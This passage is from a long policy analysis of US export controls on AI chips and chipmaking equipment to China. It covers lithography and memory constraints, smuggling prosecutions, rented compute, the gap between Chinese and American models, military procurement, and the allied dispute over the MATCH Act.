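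In the table below, the die size is still the 910C's and every scanner runs at half speed. In the first row, China adds 45 scanners to the original 90. AEI says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. There is no published failure rate for scanners that miss it, so the last two rows assume, purely for illustration, that a third of the working machines fail every six months.

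| Case | Working scanners | Chips at 20% yield | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanners still arriving | 135 | 13.0 million | 25.9 million | 45.4 million |
| No new scanners | 90 | 8.6 million | 17.3 million | 30.2 million |
| No servicing, after one year | 40 | 3.8 million | 7.7 million | 13.4 million |
| No servicing, after two years | 18 | 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 6.0 million |

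These figures are limits on what the scanners could print in a year, not forecasts of production. By these estimates, a ban on new scanners would only prevent growth, and its effect would be delayed because a fab needs 6 to 18 months to order a machine and start making chips with it. Cutting off servicing would reduce existing capacity by more than half in a year and by 80% in two. Better yields could make up for the loss in the first year but not in the second.

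Yields would probably fall, because a fab that exposes the same layer several times must align each exposure almost perfectly. A poorly maintained scanner might drift out of alignment and become useless for AI chips while still printing ordinary ones. In that case, AI chip output would fall first, and sooner than the table suggests. Even then, shipments would hold up at first because customers would still receive chips already in production. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

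However, every figure in the table is above Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output in 2026. If Beijing reserved its best scanners for AI chips, it might keep that output steady for a year or two while chips for phones and other products ran short. Ending servicing is still the strongest of the lithography measures, but it could be slow to reduce AI chip output as long as China has scanners to spare.

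### Why memory may matter sooner

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. They expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if it had plenty of memory.

The HBM forecast has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will support about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Even so, Huawei's total is about five times what Patel and colleagues expected, because the company found other kinds of memory:

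| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading AI models. The chip is meant for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer, which needs a lot of calculation but moves less data. It can't do everything that a chip with HBM can, but it shows how quickly a company may find a partial substitute. Models in which a missing component simply stops production will overstate the effect of an embargo.

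Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei's later growth depends heavily on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If an embargo froze CXMT's HBM production at 30,000 wafers a month, its output at the end of 2028 would be 30% of that forecast. A complete freeze is unlikely, because CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. But it still buys advanced equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical connections through HBM stacks. An American ban that Japan didn't join would leave that supply open, so the difference between rungs 3 and 4 is large for memory too.

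Lithography will matter more as the memory shortage eases. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but will have only 11 times as much by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, largely because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. A ban that barely reduced Huawei's output in 2027 could therefore reduce it much more later in the decade.

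### Chinese computing power with and without American chips

Different chips are easier to compare when converted into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of calculation. An H200 counts as roughly one H100 because it uses the same processor with better memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million.

The table adds American exports to Huawei's output and subtracts them from Nvidia's. The middle row assumes China receives all the chips BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked for 3.4 million. The last row uses CFR's scenario of three million H200s.

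| American chips delivered in 2026 | China's supply, in H100 equivalents | Nvidia's remaining output compared with China's supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 million | 26 times as large |
| 880,000, all as powerful as an H200 | 1.8 million | 13 times |
| 3 million H200s | 3.9 million | 5 times |

These ratios are rough because they leave out other Chinese chipmakers, Google's chips and smuggled processors, and because not all of Nvidia's remaining chips go to American companies. But they show why advocates of a ban at rung 1 worry about large exports of the H200. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

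IFP finds an even larger effect. With no exports or smuggling, it expects the United States to acquire 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 can't, and it's unclear how much AI companies will use that ability. In a separate model of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, IFP starts from an American advantage of 31 times. B30A sales shrink it to less than 4 times, and in the most aggressive case, which includes comparable chips from other American companies, China acquires slightly more computing power than the United States.

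IFP's starting assumption about Huawei's output now looks too favourable to the United States. According to the Hudson Institute, IFP expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Epoch AI's more recent estimate works out at nearly 390,000.

The export scenarios were wrong in the other direction. CFR thought Beijing's refusal to let in the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s if Washington let them. Beijing then held up H200 imports as well, and few of the chips had arrived by the autumn. China's actual supply in 2026 is therefore probably much closer to the table's first row than its last.

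### What the forecasts for 2028 assume

Investment banks are more optimistic about Chinese chipmakers than most of the research groups. JPMorgan expects China to ship five million AI chips in 2028, up from about one million in 2025, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to produce $91 billion of AI chips that year, slightly more than the $88 billion it expects Chinese customers to spend, according to Aigazine. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

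These forecasts differ more in tone than in substance. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should roughly match an H100 in processing speed, but five million of them would be only about 5% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Bernstein's forecast is also in dollars rather than computing power. China could meet all its own demand by that measure and still have far less computing power than the United States, especially if its customers pay more for each unit of it.

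All these forecasts depend on Huawei's plans, which keep changing. CFR expected the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch one version in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that the company admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. If half of the two million chips in CFR's middle case for 2027 were 960s instead of 950s, Huawei's computing power would be about 50% higher, but still only 1.5% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

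Huawei plans to stack processor dies in the 2030s to fit more transistors into a chip without EUV. It expects to first use the method in an AI chip in 2030. Many of the machines that bond the dies are outside today's export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 45% of its revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Another important supplier, EV Group, is Austrian. An embargo limited to lithography would not block this method, and an embargo on all chipmaking equipment would need the cooperation of more governments than the Dutch and Japanese.

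## Whether fewer chips have held back Chinese AI and its military use

The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power built since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones. China's shortage of chips is therefore a poor measure of how far its AI lags, let alone its military.

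### Smuggled chips

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company, to China. A firm in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many went on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants misled Super Micro's auditors and tried to mislead government inspectors.

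On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant to the case. They now allege that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new defendant, Shuwei Shao, runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors link to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military (Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026)). Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that the company makes components for missile and radar systems.

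These are mostly still allegations. One of the original defendants pleaded guilty in October, and Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The other two are fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang, who told senators that diversion probably happens with his "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

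In a smaller case, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, investigators in this and similar cases worked out months or years later, from shipping and payment records, where the chips had gone. Company checks do stop some attempts. After prosecutors charged three people in March with trying to send chips to China through Thailand, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received nothing (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

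### How many chips got through

Publicly alleged cases add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that, so an error in either would change the total a lot. The Megaspeed figure is particularly uncertain because it is the difference between the roughly 136,000 Nvidia processors that the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia later found at its sites. Some of the missing processors may never have reached China. Epoch AI also treated the two cases as separate, but the December indictment makes it more likely that some servers are in both figures. If the smaller case lay entirely inside the larger one, the total would fall to about 170,000.

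To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling has come to light. Its best guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, which puts the true total at between 1.25 and 10 times the known one. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. A second method multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

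Other estimates are lower but have overlapping ranges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. The overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's second method both borrow from the CNAS model. ChinaTalk also raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

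Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If the servers missing from Malaysia's records all contained AI chips and sold at the prices in the Super Micro case, they would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Some may have been ordinary servers, and countries often record the same trade differently, but a flow of that size through one country would fit the larger estimates.

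### Rented chips

Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk's estimates of what they could use by early 2026 are:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
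| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk got almost the same figure by working backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, but acknowledges that its estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong and match by chance.

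A ban at rung 1 or 2 would directly stop only new legal purchases, which make up one of the two smallest rows and had nearly ceased by November 2026. A rule on renting could matter more. Rented chips seem suitable for large-scale training, despite ChinaTalk's view that distance rules this out. The chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but the engineers supervising them can be in another country. Alibaba and ByteDance have both moved training abroad, according to TechSpot.

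Renting chips was generally legal until BIS's November rule. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have deliberately left rentals unrestricted, because they let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept revenue with American companies and left something to restrict later. Washington would lose all three benefits if Chinese developers moved to chips in China. BIS also has little power over rentals inside the United States, since selling a chip to an American data centre isn't an export.

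### Would a wider ban shrink the leak?

A ban makes smuggled chips more valuable by removing legal alternatives. In the three months after Washington tightened controls and stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers brought about $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that these were about 24,000 chips with the combined processing speed of 44,000 H100s. The roughly 300,000 H20s that China had been buying legally each quarter provided about the same total speed, though the H20 is better at running models than its speed suggests.

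The H20 ban doesn't fully explain the growth in smuggling in 2025. Many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which had only recently become available and which Washington had never allowed China to buy. Dealers would have wanted to sell them even if the H20 had stayed legal. Epoch AI attributes only part of the growth to the changes in the controls.

A new ban on the H200 would raise the rewards of smuggling less now, because so few of the chips are arriving legally. A ban on chipmaking equipment could raise them more. If it reduced Huawei's output, Chinese companies would offer more for Nvidia chips at the same time as BIS had to start policing foreign toolmakers. A complete ban would make enforcement easier in one respect, though. While some Chinese companies own H200s legally, an investigator who finds one in a Chinese data centre can't assume it was smuggled. If BIS had never licensed any,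 every H200 found there would be evidence of a violation.

BIS is small for this work. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and 25 by the time of its budget request for 2027 (Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*). Its 2026 budget is $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*, though it had asked for $303 million.

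Epoch AI says smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, smugglers and middlemen would have earned $255 million to $510 million, before their costs, from the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025. Even the lower figure exceeds BIS's annual budget.

BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). It would also post 40 more officers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that fines would cover the cost of the agents (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). That is plausible for companies like Applied Materials, which have money and American offices. It applies less to smuggling, because a suspect can stay in China.

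More staff would also help only if BIS acted on what they found. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors did not tie the company to a smuggling case until December 2026. Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended its record in July and called penalties under earlier administrations "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Penalties have risen, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that training and outreach for companies have slowed. This is a problem because smugglers rely on deceiving those companies.

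A wider ban would probably still reduce the total number of chips reaching China, since smugglers would struggle to match Nvidia's former sales there. But without better enforcement, a larger share of the chips that arrived would be smuggled, and a larger share of those would be Nvidia's best.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese AI companies have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading American ones because it was trained with less computing power. When the company released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting how many people could use the larger version, V4-Pro. It expected to cut the price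 once Huawei's new Ascend systems arrived.

The chip shortage seems to have limited research at Alibaba. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of its Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to its next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

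Tencent's statements about its chip supply have been mixed. Early in 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough chips to train several more generations of models. In November it reported that capital spending had fallen by about a quarter from a year earlier, and Lau blamed the supply of AI chips. Both statements may be true, because a company can have enough chips to train a model but too few to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

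Companies have reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it can excuse a disappointing model or lower spending than investors expected. But these admissions are unlikely to be propaganda, because Beijing likes to present China as increasingly self-sufficient. Even analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times accept that the shortage has some effect. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes one who said the gap with the best American models "could persist for quite some time" and pointed to the cost of large training clusters. Another said that companies planning to run models on the H200 would have to revise their plans.

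Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them. Tao notes that V4-Pro runs on several Ascend systems. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gave two general reasons in 2025: the domestic chips had many defects, and they were spread across too many developers for any one developer to build a very large cluster.

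### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 Chinese models had reached each new level of ability an average of seven months after American ones. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months.

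The size of the gap depends on the test. The government used some tests that developers had not seen, which makes it harder for a model to do well just by having seen the questions before. The gap looks much smaller when people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model's lead in such comparisons fell from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025. Many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two good models is better, so these ratings are a poor guide to the hardest scientific or programming work.

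A gap of a few months can conceal a large shortage of chips, because the leaders are moving so fast. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Meanwhile the largest training runs have grown roughly fourfold a year. Together, these trends improve the leaders' position about twelvefold a year:

lag in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ log(12)

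A developer with the same methods but a tenth of the computing power would be about 11 months behind. The measured gap of seven or eight months corresponds to between a fifth and a quarter of the computing power. By the same formula, an embargo that halved Chinese developers' computing power would add a little over three months to their lag.

This formula is only a rough guide because it uses growth rates from past years and assumes that Chinese developers' computing power grows as fast as their competitors'. If an embargo stopped that growth rather than cutting computing power once, the gap would keep widening. The formula also applies only to the best model each side can train. A shortage that delays the best model by three months could still prevent companies from offering it to half their customers.

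### Efficient methods, open models and distillation

Engineering affects the gap as well as hardware. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became famous because its final training run used just 2,048 Nvidia H800s and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until October 2023, which undercuts some people's claim that V3 proved the controls had failed. V3 is evidence of what good engineers can do with a modest number of nearly top-class chips, but we can infer little from it about what they could do without them.

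The controls may have encouraged that engineering. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary that attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency to both export restrictions and tighter finance. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips. Efficient methods therefore lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability without necessarily closing the gap between Chinese and American AI.

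Chinese companies also release many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. BOFIT says the companies hope to win market share this way and then sell cloud and support services. Under a hardware embargo, open release would still spread good methods quickly among Chinese developers, so a company with few chips could start from a competitor's model instead of training its own.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That many good examples could be useful in the last stages of training, where DeepSeek had used only about 800,000 for its R1 reasoning model,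 though the number is tiny compared with the trillions of words in a model's basic training. Anthropic favours tight chip controls and competes with these companies, so its view of how much distillation matters deserves some caution.

These causes overlap too much to say how many months of the gap come from each. Distillation partly hides a chip shortage by saving computing power, and smuggling partly hides it by supplying more chips. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, V4's performance shows what DeepSeek could do with banned chips, and a well-enforced ban might have produced a larger gap.

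Some of China's six leading AI firms would also have lacked the money to buy as many chips as American firms, even if Washington had allowed the sales. Epoch AI estimates that the six earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Money is less of a constraint for Alibaba and Tencent, which have large profits from other businesses.

There is also no useful record from before the controls. They began in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost the whole race to build chatbots has taken place under them. The rules have changed repeatedly since then, and companies have drawn on stockpiles after each change. Even a sudden widening of the gap could be ambiguous. CNBC reported in November that the gap might grow through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to prevent distillation, and if both happen at once, it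 will be difficult to tell which one worked.

### What the armed forces have bought

The Chinese military used American chips well before the controls. In public procurement records from 2020, researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, found 97 AI chips ordered by military units and state defence companies, nearly all of them designed by American firms. In January 2024 Reuters found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had kept buying restricted Nvidia chips since the 2022 ban, usually a few at a time.

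C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes were still buying restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but their purchases were not necessarily all military, since universities with defence contracts also do civilian research in fields such as chemistry and medicine. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

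People who think an embargo would barely affect the military point out that these orders are small. DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, and a server with eight H200s can hold it in memory. If all 56 chips were H200s, they could run seven copies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. A crackdown that stopped 90% of them would still have let through 28,000. The armed forces could also use Chinese chips. One per cent of Huawei's estimated output in 2026 would match the combined speed of 8,800 H100s.

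The opposing argument is that military advantage will depend on the largest AI systems, which need enormous numbers of chips. Training V3 on those 56 chips would take nearly six years, even if each were as fast as an H800. An army that wants to search millions of satellite images or intercepted messages every day also needs a lot of computing power. US Department of Justice prosecutors said in a 2025 smuggling case that China wants AI for military modernisation and for designing and testing weapons of mass destruction.

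But the military doesn't have to train a leading model itself. It can wait for a civilian company to train one and then run it on a few servers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that tenders from Chinese military bodies increasingly mentioned DeepSeek. A year earlier, it had found that researchers with military links had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work.

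An embargo could therefore slow most military AI only by slowing civilian AI. Adding three months to the civilian lag would hardly matter for a missile or logistics system that takes years to enter service. It could matter in cyber operations, where a slightly better model may find a weakness that the other side has not yet repaired. An embargo would also do more to hinder work that constantly needs many chips, such as analysing surveillance on a national scale. But Beijing could give the military priority for whatever chips China had and let commercial users bear the shortage.

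Procurement records can't show how much having fewer chips has held back the Chinese military's use of AI, because they omit secret purchases and don't show what a buyer would have done without the chip. In a 2025 review of patent applications by military researchers, Reuters found that more than twice as many mentioned Nvidia's A100 as mentioned Huawei's Ascend. The researchers evidently preferred Nvidia, but some were already using Huawei's chips.

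## How allies and Beijing respond

An embargo on chipmaking equipment would depend on a few foreign companies and the governments that license their exports. The MATCH Act would give those governments a deadline to match American equipment controls, and the Dutch have spent much of 2026 lobbying against it. But the Netherlands and Japan have tightened their rules under American pressure before, and their companies probably couldn't defy Washington for long. Beijing may be the harder problem, because it can withhold materials that American and allied factories need. In 2025 it used rare earths, metals essential for strong magnets, to get Washington to suspend a new export rule.

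### The companies an embargo depends on

ASML and Nikon are the only established makers of DUV immersion lithography machines, and Nikon sells far fewer than ASML. Canon makes older types of lithography machine. Tokyo Electron sells about nine in ten of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the pattern after exposure. A new Chinese production line for advanced chips would struggle without Tokyo Electron's machines, even if ASML kept selling lithography machines to China.

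These companies rely on specialised suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes light sources that compete with those from ASML's subsidiary Cymer.

China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, or about €8.8 billion. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* gives 33%, probably because that figure excludes servicing. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, largely because other customers are buying more. Its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). At that pace, 20% of a year's sales would be about €9.4 billion, so ASML's revenue from China may not have shrunk in euros.

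Estimates of what MATCH would cost the company vary with how much of that business it would lose:

- IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, which is nearly everything ASML sells in China. Servicing accounts for $1 billion to $1.5 billion.
- The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). It thought ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers.
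- JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in early December, as Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports. That is half of China's present share, so the bank seems to expect ASML to keep some Chinese business or replace it.

ASML may be able to sell its new scanners to other countries while the AI boom lasts, but the income from servicing DUV machines already in Chinese fabs can't be earned elsewhere. IO+ puts the number of those machines at more than 300.

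Japan's exposure is at least as large as the Netherlands' but spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron earned roughly 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, compared with 36% for ASML in 2024. In early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China. Screen, which makes cleaning tools, and Advantest, which makes chip testers, also sell there. Most of these Japanese companies would lose few sales under a ban limited to immersion lithography, but all of them would be affected by a ban on all chipmaking equipment.

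### How Washington got the 2023 controls

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls first and asked its allies to follow. On 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed in Washington to restrict exports of some chipmaking equipment. The three governments never published the agreement, and neither ally's rules named China. This made it a little easier for the two allies to deny joining an American campaign.

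Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, 177 days after the agreement. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, 217 days after it. Both governments took longer than the 150 days that the December version of MATCH would allow, even though they had already agreed to act.

In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of two older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the same machines, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch accepted a wider control partly to take back the licensing decisions. MATCH would use the same pressure on a much larger scale.

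In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both controlled exports of goods that weren't on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which exports are sensitive. CSIS argues that the two countries can't do this, which overstates the difficulty. They had little choice but to act outside the arrangement, because Russia is a member and can block additions to its lists. The Dutch minister used a provision of EU law that lets member states control exports on security grounds, and didn't need a new act of parliament.

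CSIS is more persuasive about the difficulties Washington would have in negotiating with allies. BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut its staff's contact with foreign governments. The European Union has no equivalent of BIS, so Washington would have to negotiate enforcement with each member state separately.

### The argument over the MATCH Act

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to discuss the bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*). The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. According to Darroch, the Dutch hoped membership would persuade Congress that they were reliable partners and that ASML needed no further restrictions, but MATCH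 still went into the defence bill.

European officials became blunter as a vote approached:

- On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions.
- On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far.
- On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."
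- In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given existing rules and agreements.

In these statements, the Europeans object mainly to who decides on export controls. Šefčovič's wording leaves room for controls that allies agree on. The Dutch government does not seem to have ruled out tighter controls either. ABC News reports that Jetten promised to look for "a common solution" with the Americans, and Quell adds that the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass. Chinese state media have exploited the European statements, and People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) uses several of them to argue that Washington is alienating its allies.

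Sjoerdsma returned to Washington on 9 December for two days of talks, after telling reporters that the Netherlands could not accept the law taking effect.

Japan has said much less in public. It was already in a dispute with China that began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could respond to an attack on Taiwan. Beijing has since restricted exports to Japan and taxed some Japanese chemicals. A new ban on selling Japanese chipmaking equipment to China could worsen the dispute. Bloomberg reported that Toyota privately warned Japanese officials in 2024 that Beijing might cut off critical minerals if Tokyo tightened its equipment controls further.

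Tokyo also has reason to doubt that Washington would help. Japan had expected stronger American support against the Chinese measures, according to The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026). However, Trump reportedly urged Xi to lift the restrictions when they met in September (Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*).

In October, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The company also warned Dutch MPs that the restrictions could provoke Chinese retaliation, Stan reports. ASML has an interest in saying so, but it also knows better than almost anyone how hard its machines are to copy. Critics of the bill add that Chinese engineers could take apart the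 scanners they already have. They can do that now, but a fab that depends on ASML's engineers for servicing has good reason to leave a working machine alone, and ending servicing would remove that reason.

John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, answers that ASML will face Chinese competition anyway. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing was bound to use ASML's machines to develop Chinese competitors, which would eventually drive ASML and other foreign suppliers from the market. If he is right, continued sales to China give ASML a few more good years and Chinese chipmakers more capacity.

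The sponsors also think voluntary alignment has been too slow, and they have a strong case. According to IO+, Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, after the Dutch and Japanese controls had taken effect. More than four years after the first American rules, the Dutch can still license sales and repairs that the Americans would refuse. A European could reply that Washington chose to exempt its allies and has set a poor example by licensing the H200 for a share of the revenue.

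### What an ally could do at the deadline

If MATCH becomes law, the Dutch and Japanese governments will have three main options.

| Option | Sales to China | Who decides on licences | Could it work within 150 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | Lost for the listed tools | The ally's own government | Perhaps, if it moves faster than in 2023 |
| Resist | Mostly lost if companies obey the US | BIS | Yes, but it might not save any sales |
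| Help firms remove US parts | Kept, if the redesign succeeds | The ally's own government | No |

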